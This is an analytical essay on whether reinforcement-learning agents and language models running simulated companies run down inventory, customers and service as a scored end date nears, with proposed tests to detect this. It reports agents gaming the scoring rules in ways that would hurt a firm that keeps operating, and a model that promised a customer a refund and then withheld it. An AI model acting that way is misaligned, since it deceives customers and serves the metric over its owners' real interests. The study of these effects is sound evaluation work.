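An agent can behave differently near the end of an episode only if it can tell that the end is near. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a two-state game. The agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump to a second state for a reward of 1, but every later step in the second state gives a reward of −1. The best plan is to wait until the final step and then jump. An agent can learn this plan if it sees how much time remains, but without that information the best it can do is never jump.

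In another of their tests, an agent on a small grid had three steps to reach a goal worth 50 or one worth 20, with a penalty of 1 for each move. With a clock, it went to the nearer goal if it had time and otherwise stayed still to avoid the penalty. Without a clock, it always set off for the nearer goal, even when it couldn't arrive in time. Its estimates mixed episodes in which it had enough time with episodes in which it didn't.

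Pardo and colleagues also added the remaining time to the input of agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that limits how far each update can change the policy. This significantly improved performance and stability across 19 simulated control tasks. The improvement was largest without discounting, when PPO agents that weren't given the remaining time often failed badly.

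The Hopper task rewards a one-legged robot for moving forward. In 300-step episodes, the agent that was given the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the time limit, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued. Balance is the asset here, and the agent gave it up when keeping it would earn no more reward. PPO agents that were not given the remaining time did not learn the final jump.

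When Pardo and colleagues instead kept the estimated value of the last state in the learning target, an agent trained on Hopper episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps. This means the short episodes did not cause the fall.

Removing the clock doesn't reliably protect a firm, however. The dollar of service described earlier eventually returns $2 and takes 28 days to repay its cost. If the shop looks the same every evening, an agent without a clock must buy the service every evening or never. In a one-year episode, the average dollar returns $1.78 before the end date, so the agent does best to buy every time, even on the last evening. In a 30-day episode, the average dollar returns only $0.58, so the agent does best never to buy. The service is worth buying only if the episode lasts at least 65 days, so a shorter episode can lead the agent to neglect the firm from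 the first day.

In practice, the state is rarely the same every evening. Pardo and colleagues point out that other observations, such as the distance a robot has travelled, can indicate how much time has passed. In a simulated firm, a growing bank balance or a list of completed research projects could do the same.

Starting conditions can also let an agent infer the date. The supply-chain study *Iterative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts each 128-step episode with stock at preset targets and nothing in transit. An agent that can see shipments could recognise the first few periods, but this cue disappears once deliveries are under way. In *Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control* (2026), the agent observes its net inventory, four stages of outstanding orders and whether supply is available. In one version, it also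 observes the previous period's demand. The agent doesn't observe the date directly, so whether it can infer the date depends on how these quantities change during a run.

### A supply chain trained for 30 days

The clearest early case of a trained agent running down a business asset comes from *OR-Gym* (Hubbs, Perez and colleagues, 2020), an open-source library of planning problems. Hubbs, Perez and colleagues trained a PPO agent to manage a four-stage supply chain, from a raw-material producer to a shop, over 30-day episodes. Customer demand averaged 20 units a day. Each day, the agent decided how much each stage should order from the one above it, and its reward was the whole chain's profit, discounted by 3% a day. Stock left after the last day was lost.

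Hubbs and colleagues compared the agent with three other approaches. The first, an oracle, planned with the actual demand given in advance. The second, a shrinking-horizon planner, assumed average demand and replanned each day for the remaining days. The third was a base-stock policy, which orders enough to bring stock up to a fixed target. Hubbs and colleagues set the targets in two ways, by integer programming and by a search method. They also tested two versions of the problem, one in which customers waited for missing goods and one in which the chain lost those sales.

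| Method | Mean reward, customers wait | Mean reward, sales lost | Does stock fall towards day 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 546.8 | 542.7 | Yes |
| Shrinking-horizon planner | 508.0 | 485.4 | Yes |
| Trained PPO agent | 438.8 | 409.8 | Yes |
| Base-stock policy, integer programming | 388.0 | 378.5 | No |
| Base-stock policy, search method | 360.9 | 364.3 | No |

The trained agent's inventories fell as the episode progressed, as did those of the two planners that knew when the run would end. Hubbs and colleagues explain that, after training on 30-day episodes, the agent had no need to keep ordering late in the run, since extra stock would cost money to hold and wouldn't sell in time. The base-stock policies kept refilling to their targets. The agent's reward was about 13% higher than the better of these policies when customers waited for out-of-stock goods, and 8% higher when those sales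 were lost.

Those percentages overstate what the run-down alone contributed. The agent could change its orders every day in response to the state of the whole chain, while a base-stock policy only orders to meet fixed targets. The comparison doesn't show how much of the extra profit came from this flexibility and how much came from ending with less stock.

The agent also had no direct measure of time. It observed the stock at each stage and its own orders from the previous ten days, the longest delivery time. But the chain began with 400 units, two-thirds of the average monthly demand of 600, so the agent could have used falling stock to estimate how much of the episode had passed. It may instead have learned to buy fewer units than it sold throughout the month, regardless of the date, which would also make stock fall. Running the same policy with different starting stocks would help distinguish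 these explanations.

Delivery times make the run-down unusually long in this chain. Goods take ten days to reach the highest warehouse, another five to reach the next and three more to reach the shop, so anything the highest warehouse orders after day 12 can't reach a customer by day 30. A 30-day episode has little room for a steady middle phase, so inventories unsurprisingly fell over much of the run instead of only in the last few days.

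Hubbs and colleagues warn that a real supply chain would probably operate for longer than 30 days, and that letting inventories drop would harm it after that point. They suggest training the agent in a continuous environment that runs month after month.

The experiment did not measure the later harm, but its settings suggest how large it could be. Payments between stages cancel out, so the chain as a whole pays $0.50 for a unit of raw material and receives $2.00 from the customer. If an agent emptied every stage and had nothing in transit, the shop would wait at least 18 days for new goods. At 20 units a day, it would miss 360 sales and about $540 of profit, before discounting and storage costs, which is more than the trained agent's average reward for the whole month. This is an extreme case, and the final stocks in the experiment may not have been that low.

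### How credit for leftover stock changes buying

An agent can also buy too much near the end of an episode if the objective overvalues leftover stock. The objective that Madeka and colleagues set for Amazon's purchasing agents has no end date, but each simulated run must stop somewhere. They list three ways to value the stock left at that point: at zero, as if the retailer shut down; at a fraction of its purchase cost, as if the supplier took it back; or at an estimate of what another policy would earn from it.

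Madeka and colleagues note that the choice affects what the agent learns. The agent will be cautious about buying extra if the simulator discards leftover stock, while a high return price encourages it to buy more. Under the last-order rule from the inventory section, for the product that sells for $40 and costs $26, raising the credit for leftovers from nothing to $25 moves the best last order from the 35th to the 93rd percentile of demand. At any return price above $26, the agent would profit from every unsold unit, so it would buy as many as the rules allowed.

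In their main tests, Madeka and colleagues trained agents on 104 weeks of data from 80,000 products and tested them on the last 19 weeks of the dataset, with a terminal value of zero for the remaining stock. They saw "no substantial performance difference" with other terminal values. Elsewhere, they describe the terminal value in this application as a fixed percentage of the cost of the remaining stock, so it is unclear which value the agents were trained with.

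The result measures total performance over 19 weeks, which could change little even if a policy left much less stock on the last day. The agents' inputs may also have limited the effect. They included inventory, past orders, prices and the distance to public holidays, which can indicate the season but not how many weeks of the run remain.

Madeka and colleagues then tested their best agent in Amazon's real operations for 26 weeks, on 10,000 products randomly divided between the agent and the existing system. The agent held about 12% less inventory, with no statistically detectable change in revenue. Low stock alone therefore does not show that an agent is running down its inventory, since it may need less stock to make the same sales.

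### What newer studies have tested

Work since *OR-Gym* (2020) and the Amazon study (2022) has mostly compared total profit or avoided the end date by design. Perez, Hubbs and colleagues returned to the supply-chain problem with stronger planners in *Algorithmic Approaches to Inventory Management Optimization* (2022). Planning over several possible demand paths earned the most profit, while reinforcement learning produced "more balanced inventory policies" that might cope better with disruptions. Balance across the network could help a firm that keeps operating, but it doesn't show how much stock the agent leaves on the last day.

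Some recent systems reward something other than cash. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a full-scale deployment on Alibaba's Tmall shopping platform, where each policy runs for one episode of T days until the next retraining. The agent's reward combines the share of days that end out of stock with the average time a unit spends in stock. An order that would arrive after day T affects neither measure, so the agent gains nothing by cancelling it, whereas an agent scored on cash would save the purchase price. The Tmall reward therefore removes one incentive to stop ordering, but it gives the agent no reason to prepare for the days after T.

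Maintenance researchers often assume that the system will run forever. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a discount factor of 0.8 per step, leaves time out of the state and cuts off training episodes after 50 steps. At the first step, a reward 50 steps later has a weight of only about 0.00001, so the cut-off hardly matters, but at step 48 the first reward after the cut-off has a weight of about one half. If the training method treated the cut-off as a termination, it would undervalue repairs in the last few steps of each episode. Because the policy does not take time as an input, this error would slightly affect repairs at all steps rather than cause a visible drop at the end.

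*Leaf It to Renewal* (2025) minimises the long-run cost of maintenance per unit of time, so its objective has no end date. It treats an endless horizon as a good approximation when each component's life is much shorter than the system's. The approximation may be reasonable for a filter in a factory that will operate for decades, but less so for the factory's main boiler. Designs like this can prevent an agent from running down assets, but they don't test what an agent scored to a fixed date would do.

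A simple way to look for an end-of-episode effect is to inspect the policy. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) fixes the date at t = 0, varies the stock on hand and the stock due to arrive, and plots how much the agent orders in each case. For an agent that observes the date, the same plots for the last few dates would show whether it orders less from the same stock position. The study also notes that its agent has little information about states it seldom visits in training. An agent whose simulator always resets to full shelves might therefore handle empty shelves badly if it had to keep running the firm after the end date.

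There appears to be no published experiment in which a trained reinforcement-learning agent cuts customer goodwill or research near the end of an episode. There is also no direct evidence on late changes to prices or maintenance. The closest set-up for goodwill is *gym-invmgmt* (Barati and Hu, 2026), a successor to *OR-Gym*. Its episodes last 30 periods, its basic observations include the time and the level of goodwill, and its reward assigns no value to anything left at the end. Goodwill falls by 10% whenever the shop runs out of stock and rises by 1% in every other period, within fixed limits. Average demand is proportional to goodwill.

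A stockout therefore lowers demand by about 11% for the rest of the episode, compared with a period in which the shop met all its orders, as long as sentiment stays within those limits. If demand would otherwise be 20 units a day, a stockout on day 10 loses the shop about 44 later sales, one on day 29 loses about two, and one on day 30 loses none. The agent still pays a shortage penalty on the last day, but it no longer has any reason to protect goodwill. An exact profit-maximiser should accept a greater risk of stockouts as the end approaches.

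Barati and Hu report profit over whole episodes, which can't show whether their agents stripped assets near the end. This measure also favours policies that finish with little stock, because it counts the cost of buying goods but only the sales made by day 30. In the goodwill scenarios, the strongest learned agents earned 71% to 73% of the profit of a reference planner that had advance information about demand. With a gap that large, mistakes in ordinary purchasing could easily hide any change in the last few days.

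## What do language models running simulated companies do in the final weeks?

The agent in *OR-Gym* learned to finish with little stock by playing the same 30 days many times. A language model that runs a simulated company gets no such practice during the test. It has to work out from the scoring rule and the date in its instructions when new orders will arrive too late to sell. At least two models do this well. The evidence that models run down customers and service because the end is near is weaker, since they also lose customers and cut spending long before the end date.

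### What the benchmarks count on the last day

Which assets a model has reason to run down depends on what the benchmark counts at the end. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has models run a fictional subscription-software company that starts with $1 million and no customers. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has them sell online for a year, starting with ¥100,000. The table compares these two with *CEO Arena* and the two versions of Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs created.

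| Benchmark | What the model runs | Length of a run | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | A vending machine | About 2,000 messages | Cash plus the value of unsold products |
| Vending-Bench 2 | A vending business | 365 days | The money balance |
| *CEO-Bench* | A software company | 500 days | Cash |
| *CEO Arena* | One of eight competing sellers | 500 days | Cash plus stock at about 31% of its purchase cost, minus the opening value on the same basis |
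| *E-Commerce Bench* | Up to four online shops | 365 days | Total assets |

How a benchmark scores unsold goods matters most for the agent's last orders. Each dollar of unsold stock lowers the agent's score by 69 cents in *CEO Arena* and by the full dollar in Vending-Bench 2. *CEO-Bench* has no goods to sell off, so its agents can only run down their customer base, product quality, reputation and research.

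None of these rules counts sales after the last day, although the companies have no reason to close then. Fan and colleagues class running a business as a continuing task, meaning one with no final state, but their simulation scores companies on total assets at the end of the year. In the terms used earlier, they score a truncation as if it were a termination.

Yan and colleagues mention two more benchmarks of this kind. CoffeeBench tests a coffee roaster that deals with fixed types of background agent, and EnterpriseArena tests how a model allocates a company's resources over a long period. *CEO Arena* and *CEO-Bench* show the final weeks in more detail, because both publish some of the agents' late decisions, notes and accounts.

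### Ten days without an order

In *CEO Arena*, an agent's reorder targets stay in force between its weekly decisions, and the simulator buys goods every day to bring stock back up to them. In one run that Yan and colleagues describe, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the targets for all three products to zero on day 490, effective day 491. In the last ten days the firm bought nothing, took in $39,775 in revenue and paid $5,840 in costs, so its cash rose from $549,476 to $583,411. It finished with no goods on the way and 53 units in stock, which counted for $817 in its final score of $68,228.

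Day 491 fits the calendar of last possible orders given earlier. By then it was too late to order the most expensive product, though an exact planner might have bought a little more of the cheapest. But the targets could not be changed again until day 497, and leaving one in place until then would also have meant buying goods that could not arrive in time.

Cash rose mostly because the firm stopped replacing the goods it sold. At the market's opening prices, goods that sell for $39,775 cost about $25,000 to replace. If Astra had kept replacing them, only about 31% of that spending would have counted toward the score. Stopping raised the score by roughly $17,000, a quarter of the final score, assuming the extra orders would not have increased sales before day 500.

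A firm that kept operating after day 500 would have been worse off. It would have the $25,000 in cash, but its remaining stock would last only about a day. If customers kept buying at the same rate, and the share of lost sales matched the earlier inventory example, a week's wait for deliveries would cost it about $6,500 in profit. This rough estimate leaves out any fall in customer satisfaction. In the simulation, nobody takes over on day 501, so Astra was right to wind down.

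The accounts contain less information about the firm's other assets. Overheads come to at least $4,000 over ten days, even at the lowest capacity, which leaves at most $184 a day for advertising, customer support, reliability, development, storage and repairs. Astra's advertising averaged about $72 a day across all its runs, so the total doesn't show whether it cut advertising late.

### What the other runs show

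Yan and colleagues chose this case after seeing the results. They say it illustrates how the market works but does not measure how much the decision affected the ranking. They picked a middling Astra run, with a score well below the model's average. The stock left at the end of every main run gives a broader picture. Each agent played 24 times, in different line-ups and under three sets of random events. One of the nine agents follows a fixed rule instead of using a language model.

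| Agent | Mean score | Mean credit for leftover stock | Approximate cost of replacing that stock | Bankruptcies in 24 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $116,940 | $1,090 | $3,500 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $98,440 | $1,360 | $4,400 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $8,040 | $2,630 | $8,500 | 0 |
| Fixed rule | −$47,300 | $4,000 | $13,000 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$114,500 | $9,700 | $31,000 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$119,790 | $5,030 | $16,000 | 0 |
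| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,330 | $5,420 | $18,000 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,360 | $15,860 | $51,000 | 3 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$434,880 | $12,020 | $39,000 | 9 |

The fixed rule is a useful comparison because it ignores the date. Every day, including the last, it restocks to 150, 100 and 50 units of the three products, which have a salvage value of exactly $4,000. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, finished with stock worth about a quarter and a third of that, respectively, but they may have held less stock throughout.

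Their sales make that explanation unlikely. Astra sold about 47 units a day on average and had roughly 90 left over, or two days of sales. Sol's leftover stock also equals about two days of sales. These figures include goods the firm had paid for but not yet received. The fastest delivery takes five days, so a firm that means to keep selling at its average rate needs at least five days' worth of goods in stock or on order. Unless sales collapsed in the last weeks, both models must usually have let their stock fall near the end. The single case therefore looks typical of Astra, and probably of Sol.

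Large amounts of leftover stock don't show that the other models were looking after the firm. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ended with about as much stock as it was given on the first day, but lost $314,360 on average. More than half of the leftover stock figure for ByteDance's Doubao comes from a single run. On day 105 of that run, the model raised two of its reorder targets to 10,000 units. The firm spent $469,372 on goods the next day and went bankrupt on day 110, holding stock valued at $151,610 in the score.

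Some late orders may have been automatic rather than chosen by the model. A model that uses up its weekly allowance of replies without confirming a decision keeps its old policies for another week. If that happens on day 490, the simulator keeps buying goods up to the old targets.

Yan and colleagues also recalculated all 216 results without the credit for leftover stock, and the ranking of the nine agents stayed the same, so it doesn't depend on the price the score gives to unsold goods. The recalculation can't show how the agents would have behaved under a different rule, because they had already made their decisions. It also still counts the cash from late sales, so agents still benefit from running down their stock.

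Valuing stock at purchase cost on both the first and the last day would have a larger effect. The score values the opening stock at $35,800 less than its purchase cost, so a firm that sold these goods at cost and had no other income or expenses would score $35,800. Part of every score is therefore a reward for turning the opening stock into cash. Under the purchase-cost valuation, the mean for Qwen 3.8 Max, from Alibaba, would fall from $8,040 to about −$22,000. Astra's would fall to about $84,000 and Sol's to about $66,000, and the ranking would again be the same.

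### Cuts made long before the end

A model can release this cash at any time, and the agents' notes show that they did so early. In one market, Astra lowered its reorder targets on day 7 from 600, 400 and 200 units to 350, 160 and 120. This cut the cost of a full warehouse from $51,800 to about $27,000, which freed about as much cash as the ten days without orders did in the other run. A permanent owner with more goods than customers wanted would have done the same.

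The models treated capacity similarly. On day 147 of one run, Astra noted that its first expansion was unnecessary for the number of customers it had, and reversed it. In the same market, Sol did the same on day 231 and also cut one reorder target from 583 units to 300. Sol's note reads, "Don't keep unused capacity just for terminal value". This clearly refers to the scoring rule, with 269 days left. But idle capacity costs $130 a day, so removing it would have been sensible even without an end date.

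The instructions encourage this reasoning by telling every agent to compare an investment's payback with the days remaining, and by stating that "projects, knowledge, and capacity have no separate terminal score value". The agents can also look up how many days are left. A model that stops research or expansion late in a *CEO Arena* run is therefore following the prompt's advice. The results are good evidence that strong models can carry out such a plan, but much weaker evidence that a model would adopt it without the hint.

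The results also don't settle whether the models let goodwill decline. Theory predicts that advertising will stop one or two months before the end, but Yan and colleagues report it only as a total for each run, so we can't tell when it stopped. The totals averaged $35,910 for Astra, $81,670 for Sol and $85,220 for Qwen.

### Companies that ran out of customers

*CEO-Bench* has the most striking examples of companies losing their customer base. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times and analysed its best run. For the leading models, this was the run with the most cash.

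| Model | Customers in its best run | Final cash in that run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | A smaller base that lasts into the final week | $12.63 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Fast early growth, then a decline to zero by day 420 | $11.31 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | A large early base, then zero by the middle of the run | $2.40 million | 1 |

Sol's and Opus 4.8's companies ended with plenty of cash and no customers, as the theory of stripping predicts, but the timing fits the theory less well. Sol's company had no customers from day 420 to day 500, which is more than two 30-day billing periods. All of its income comes from subscriptions and from advertisements shown to subscribers, so its cash could only stay level or fall during that time. A planner that wanted the highest balance on day 500 would have kept any customer who paid more than they cost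 to serve, at least until their last payment.

Opus 4.8 lost its customers even earlier. Chen and colleagues say it turned to harvesting after its early growth and became more passive once it had built up a cash reserve. On day 231 it wrote a program to estimate its remaining revenue. The output showed that about 13,700 of the roughly 16,000 customers due to renew in one week had cancelled. The company still had 269 days to run, long enough for many investments in service or product quality to pay for themselves.

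Serving the customers may have stopped being profitable, because competitors in the simulation keep raising the quality that customers expect, and their improvements get larger as the run goes on. Alternatively, both models may have preferred to protect the money they had. Or Sol may have judged that winning customers back would cost more than they would pay by day 500, which would be an effect of the end date. The customer counts are consistent with all three explanations.

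Winding down was not the most profitable course available. Chen and colleagues also tested a fixed set of rules that ignored how much time was left. Under these rules, the company spent $6,950 a day on development and advertising from day 20, as long as it had enough cash, and finished with $15.76 million, more than under any model. In the last 30 days this spending would come to $208,500. Even if all of it was wasted, ignoring the end date reduced the final balance by only about 1.3%. The comparison somewhat favours the rules, because Chen and colleagues picked the best of 24 versions after trying them all under the same random seed that the models faced.

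### Claude Fable 5's plan for the last five weeks

The clearest published example of a language model planning to reduce service as the end approaches is in a program Claude Fable 5 wrote on day 469 of its best run, when it still had 7,061 customers. The program forecasts the company's cash week by week up to day 504, the end of the week that includes day 500.

It sets out weekly spending on operations, which pays for customer support and keeps the service reliable:

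| Week ending on day | Planned spending on operations |
|---|---|
| 476 | $35,000 |
| 483 | $28,000 |
| 490 | $28,000 |
| 497 | $14,000 |
| 504 | $7,000 |

The number of customers also falls, but much more slowly than spending. If 85% of customers renew in an ordinary week, which is the program's main assumption, about 5,800 would remain at the end. Weekly spending per customer would drop from about $5 to $1.20. Over the five weeks, the plan spends $63,000 less than it would at a constant $35,000 a week.

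The billing cycle explains why this can be profitable. Every customer makes a last payment at some point in the final 30 days. After that, by the program's figures, the customer costs the company about $5 a day in computing and brings in less than nine cents a day from advertisements. Poor support can still drive away customers whose last payment is yet to come, so the company has reason to keep spending at first. That reason weakens as more of the last payments arrive, which produces the gradual decline that theory predicts for spending with diminishing returns.

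The program also plans to switch to a worse grade of service, which costs 60% less to run, for the week ending on day 490. Its estimate appears to be that only 8% of the customers due to renew that week would stay, but only 325 were due, compared with 2,300 the week after. On these figures, the switch would save about $133,000 in computing and lose about $39,000 in payments. The company sets the grade for a whole subscription plan and can't give worse service only to people who have already paid, so the switch costs least in a week with few renewals.

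A permanent owner might notice the same opportunity in any quiet week, but would also have to count the future payments lost when customers left and the harm to the company's reputation. In this case, most of that harm would come after day 500.

Even so, the plan may not have cost the company much if it had kept operating. The average customer paid about $167 a month and used about $150 of computing. At the spending levels of day 469, support and capacity cost more than the difference. A new manager could have raised prices or found better customers, but running the company as it was would have been worth very little. Cutting support in such a business can be a sound way to control costs.

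It is also unclear whether Fable 5 carried out the plan. Chen and colleagues print the program but not the settings that the model chose in the following weeks. The run ended with $12.630 million, between the program's forecasts of $12.603 million in its central scenario and $12.651 million in a favourable one. This is indirect evidence that the model followed the plan, but other combinations of spending and renewals could have produced the same figure.

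The last month hardly affected the result, whatever the model did. Cash was $12,587,222 when the model wrote the program and rose by only about $43,000 by the end, or 0.3% of the final balance. The planned cuts were worth more than that, so the balance might have fallen slightly without them.

### Models that had only 50 days

If models plan around the end date, a much shorter run should change what they do from the start. Chen and colleagues cut the run from 500 days to 50 and told the models to maximise cash over the shorter period. Every model they tested finished with less than its starting $1 million.

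Early losses can be good investments in a long run. Fable 5's best 500-day company fell to about $626,000 by day 30, as the model paid for advertising, development and capacity, but the company later made more than $12 million. A 50-day run leaves little time to earn such spending back, so an exact planner that found no quick profit would spend as little as possible and finish just under $1 million.

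Models that finished with less money than they started with may have kept investing as if they had more time, which would be the opposite of stripping, or they may have done almost nothing while paying unavoidable overheads. The size of the loss and a list of what each model bought would help to distinguish the two. Chen and colleagues conclude only that most models are still poor at coordinating their decisions towards a short-term goal.

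Cutting costs doesn't by itself show good planning. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, started spending less, waiting and protecting its cash early in its 500-day run. Its best run ended with $70,620 of the original $1 million. The cuts came too early to be related to the end date, and they evidently didn't keep the business profitable.

When Chen and colleagues ran Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in their makers' own programming tools, Claude Code and Codex, both models took far fewer steps per simulated day and earned less. The choice of software could also change any late run-down of assets, but with three runs per model under one random seed, such a change would be hard to distinguish from chance.

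### Refunds and other conduct throughout the year

Some behaviour that looks like asset stripping happens throughout the year. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, while running a business in Vending-Bench 2, promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it. Withholding a refund raises the final balance by the same amount in March as in December.

Refusing refunds would count as end-of-episode conduct only if models did it more often as the year closed. Models would have a reason to refuse more refunds late in the year if the simulator makes disappointed customers buy less, because fewer of those lost sales would fall within the scored period. To detect such a change, researchers would have to compare the share of refunds that a model pays in different months rather than rely on a single broken promise.

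Fan and colleagues also tested whether models bargained prices down as the year went on, using 8,647 repeat purchases in which a model bought the same item from the same honest supplier. They found no clear sign of this for 16 of the 18 models. The test was meant to measure learning and doesn't isolate the last few weeks, but it suggests that most of these models change their conduct less over a year than an exact planner would.

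A model can also break a promise because it no longer has a record of it. In *E-Commerce Bench*, the software deletes the oldest messages whenever the conversation nears the limit of what the model can read at once. This happened 1,495 times in 90 runs. The model can save up to 20 notes that survive these deletions. If it doesn't write down that it owes a customer money, it may fail to pay in December without having decided to keep the cash.

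## How can stripping be told from sound cost control, and does it carry over to a firm that keeps running?

There is a good case that an agent that runs down a simulated company before the last day has done its job. When GPT-6 Astra stopped ordering on day 490 in *CEO Arena*, it had the scoring rule and the date. Most readers would have called it a mistake to keep buying goods that counted for less than a third of their cost in the score.

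Nothing in the simulation continues after day 500 either. Yan and colleagues cap delivery deadlines for large business orders at that day, and no new contract opens for bids if there is no time left to deliver. The customers are programmed rules, so nobody goes without goods on day 501. An agent that kept investing for a future its instructions didn't mention would be replacing its assigned goal with one of its own, which many owners would find more worrying than depleted stock.

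The objection is to what people conclude from the score. Benchmarks of this kind are meant to measure business skill, and Chen and colleagues hope for agents that "help steer long-running organizations through uncertainty". But about a quarter of Astra's $68,228 score in that run came from stopping orders, which would not help a shop that opens the next day. Yan and colleagues caution that their results don't show these policies to be suitable for running real organisations. But some language models already run real businesses. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk about his company Andon Labs, Petersson (2026) describes a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and several radio stations.

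Both arguments are sound. Astra played correctly, but its score is still an unreliable guide to how it would manage a firm that keeps running. The defence covers stopping orders, which breaks no promise, better than it covers withholding a promised refund, which would wrong a real customer even if the shop were closing for good.

### Four tests

A cut made late in the episode may have been worth making whatever the date, or the agent may have misjudged the business for reasons unrelated to the episode's end. To call a late cut stripping, a tester needs to know what it cost the firm afterwards and whether the agent made it because the episode was ending.

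The most direct way to measure the cost of stripping is to keep the simulation running past the end date, perhaps for another year, with a fixed caretaker policy managing the firm. The tester then runs the same caretaker from the state a reference manager would have left, with the same random events, and compares the profits. The difference estimates the fall in continuation value. Subtracting the extra cash the agent collected gives the net loss.

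*CEO Arena* already includes a possible caretaker. Its rule-based firm restocks to fixed targets and normally spends $175 a day on development, advertising, reliability and support, whatever the date, so it wouldn't strip assets itself. But it advertises to only one of the three customer groups, so it would undervalue goodwill among the other two by letting it fade. The extra period must also be long enough to show the cost of missing research, because research takes months to finish. A month would be enough to show the sales lost to empty shelves.

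Neither Yan and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report a continuation of this kind. Yan and colleagues kept the final states of all 53 markets, so they could probably add one without new decisions from a language model. They would need to give the rival firms the same policies in both continuations, because a firm loses less from empty shelves when its rivals' shelves are empty too.

Changing the announced end date can show whether the date caused a cut. A tester could copy a firm on day 400, including the agent's notes, then tell one copy that the run still ends on day 500 and the other that it now ends on day 1,000. A cut that suits the business should appear in both copies, while a cut made because of the date should appear only in the copy with the day 500 end date, at roughly the time calculated earlier for that kind of spending. If the agents had different dates from day 1, they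 would build different firms, and the comparison would be much harder to interpret.

Each copy needs several runs, because a language model doesn't make the same decisions every time. Yan and colleagues ran the same markets three times with the same random events, and Astra's average score over eight line-ups was about $91,000, $55,000 and $105,000. Differences of that size could easily hide the roughly $17,000 that Astra gained by stopping orders. The tester should therefore compare orders, advertising and refunds as well as final scores.

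Chen and colleagues did something similar to this test when they shortened the whole run to 50 days, but their results show how difficult the shorter run is, not how the agents behaved near its end. The closest result comes from Pardo and colleagues' robot tasks, where agents learned to jump at the end only if they could see the time remaining.

A tester can also vary the terminal value credited for leftover stock. If an agent places a larger last order when the credit is higher, as the newsvendor rule predicts, the scoring rule was at least part of its reason for cutting stock. If its orders don't change, it either had another reason or didn't work out what the credit was worth. The test doesn't show whether the firm is healthy, since an agent that earns a generous credit may fill the warehouse just to collect it.

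Madeka and colleagues varied the terminal value but compared only total performance. Yan and colleagues changed the terminal value only after the runs had ended, and they note that testing a different reward rule or horizon would require new runs.

The easiest check is to compare the firm's assets on the last day with those in the middle of the run. Hubbs and colleagues in effect did this for inventory when they reported that stock fell towards day 30. Chen and colleagues' customer counts allow the same comparison, but it would flag GPT-5.6 Sol's company even if the company lost customers for reasons unrelated to the end date. For Claude Opus 4.8's company, the result would depend on whether the tester took the mid-run count before or after the customers left.

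Demand may also differ between the two dates. *CEO Arena* moves at random between market phases that last 60 days on average, and baseline demand is 50% higher in the busiest phase than in the slowest. A firm could therefore reasonably hold a third less stock on day 500 than on day 250. Comparing days from the same phase would be fairer.

### A handover calculation

The accounts of the Astra run show that the size of the apparent loss also depends on the reference policy. At the market's prices, only three combinations of the three products match both the 53 leftover units and their $817 credit, and each would cost between $2,618 and $2,652 to replace. The table shows what the next manager would spend to reach each of four stock levels.

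| Reference stock | Units of the three products | Full cost | Full cost as a share of the $68,228 score | Cost with 53 units already in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 600, 400 and 200 | $51,800 | 76% | $49,200 |
| Astra's targets from day 8 of another run | 350, 160 and 120 | $26,980 | 40% | $24,300 |
| Rule-based firm's targets | 150, 100 and 50 | $12,950 | 19% | $10,300 |
| Average stock left by GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported by product | About $4,400 | 6% | $1,800 |

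The opening stock is probably too high to use as a reference, because Astra cut its targets in the first week of the other run, when the end date was too far away to matter. The stock that Sol left is too low, because Sol was planning for the same end date, and using it would hide most of the run-down.

As in the earlier inventory example, the loss is the profit on sales missed while the firm waits for deliveries, not the refill cost. Suppose customers want 60 units a day, close to the firm's rate of sales in its last ten days. Each unit earns about $23 above its purchase cost, new goods take a week to arrive, and the firm loses 76% of the sales it can't fill.

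With 53 units, the firm is 367 short of the week's demand and loses about $6,400 in profit. A firm with the rule-based stock of 300 units, counting goods due within the week, would be 120 short and lose about $2,100, so the run-down costs about $4,300 by comparison. It costs the full $6,400 compared with either of the two larger stocks, which would cover the whole week if the mix of products were right. It costs only about $1,000 compared with the stock Sol left, which I estimate at around 110 units.

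The choice of reference therefore changes the loss by a factor of about six and the refill cost by a factor of 27. Quoting the refill cost alone would greatly exaggerate the harm. The fairest reference is probably the same agent with a later end date. The copied firm in the announced-date test would provide this.

### Firms with no end date

The agents in *CEO Arena* don't learn a lasting habit from playing, because the underlying models stay the same and only the agents' written notes carry over from week to week. A habit of stripping could reach a real firm if developers trained a model on many business simulations of fixed length. It could also carry over if someone moved an agent into a real shop with notes that still included an instruction to ignore anything without a terminal value.

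Developers appear to have trained models for business. According to Petersson, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 describes removing a part of the training meant to develop business skills. He thinks the removal helps explain why the model did much worse than Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench. It isn't clear from his account whether that training used episodes with a fixed end.

If a reinforcement-learning policy takes the time remaining as an input, the operator has to supply a value when the policy runs a real firm. If the operator always enters 300 days, the policy should keep paying for upkeep, as it learned to do early in an episode. If the operator restarts a one-year countdown every January, the policy may run the firm down every December. A language model usually has to judge from its instructions and records whether an end is near. It might mistake the end of a quarter, a nearly exhausted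 budget or the expiry of a supplier's contract for the end of the business.

Some of these dates are real horizons, however. If an owner rewards the agent only for this quarter's profit, the agent's objective ends with the quarter, and theory predicts the same cuts as in a simulator. The agent misreads the date only if its objective includes later profits and it acts as though they didn't count. In both cases, the owner could look for spending that repeatedly falls before such dates and recovers afterwards, although seasonal trade can produce the same pattern.

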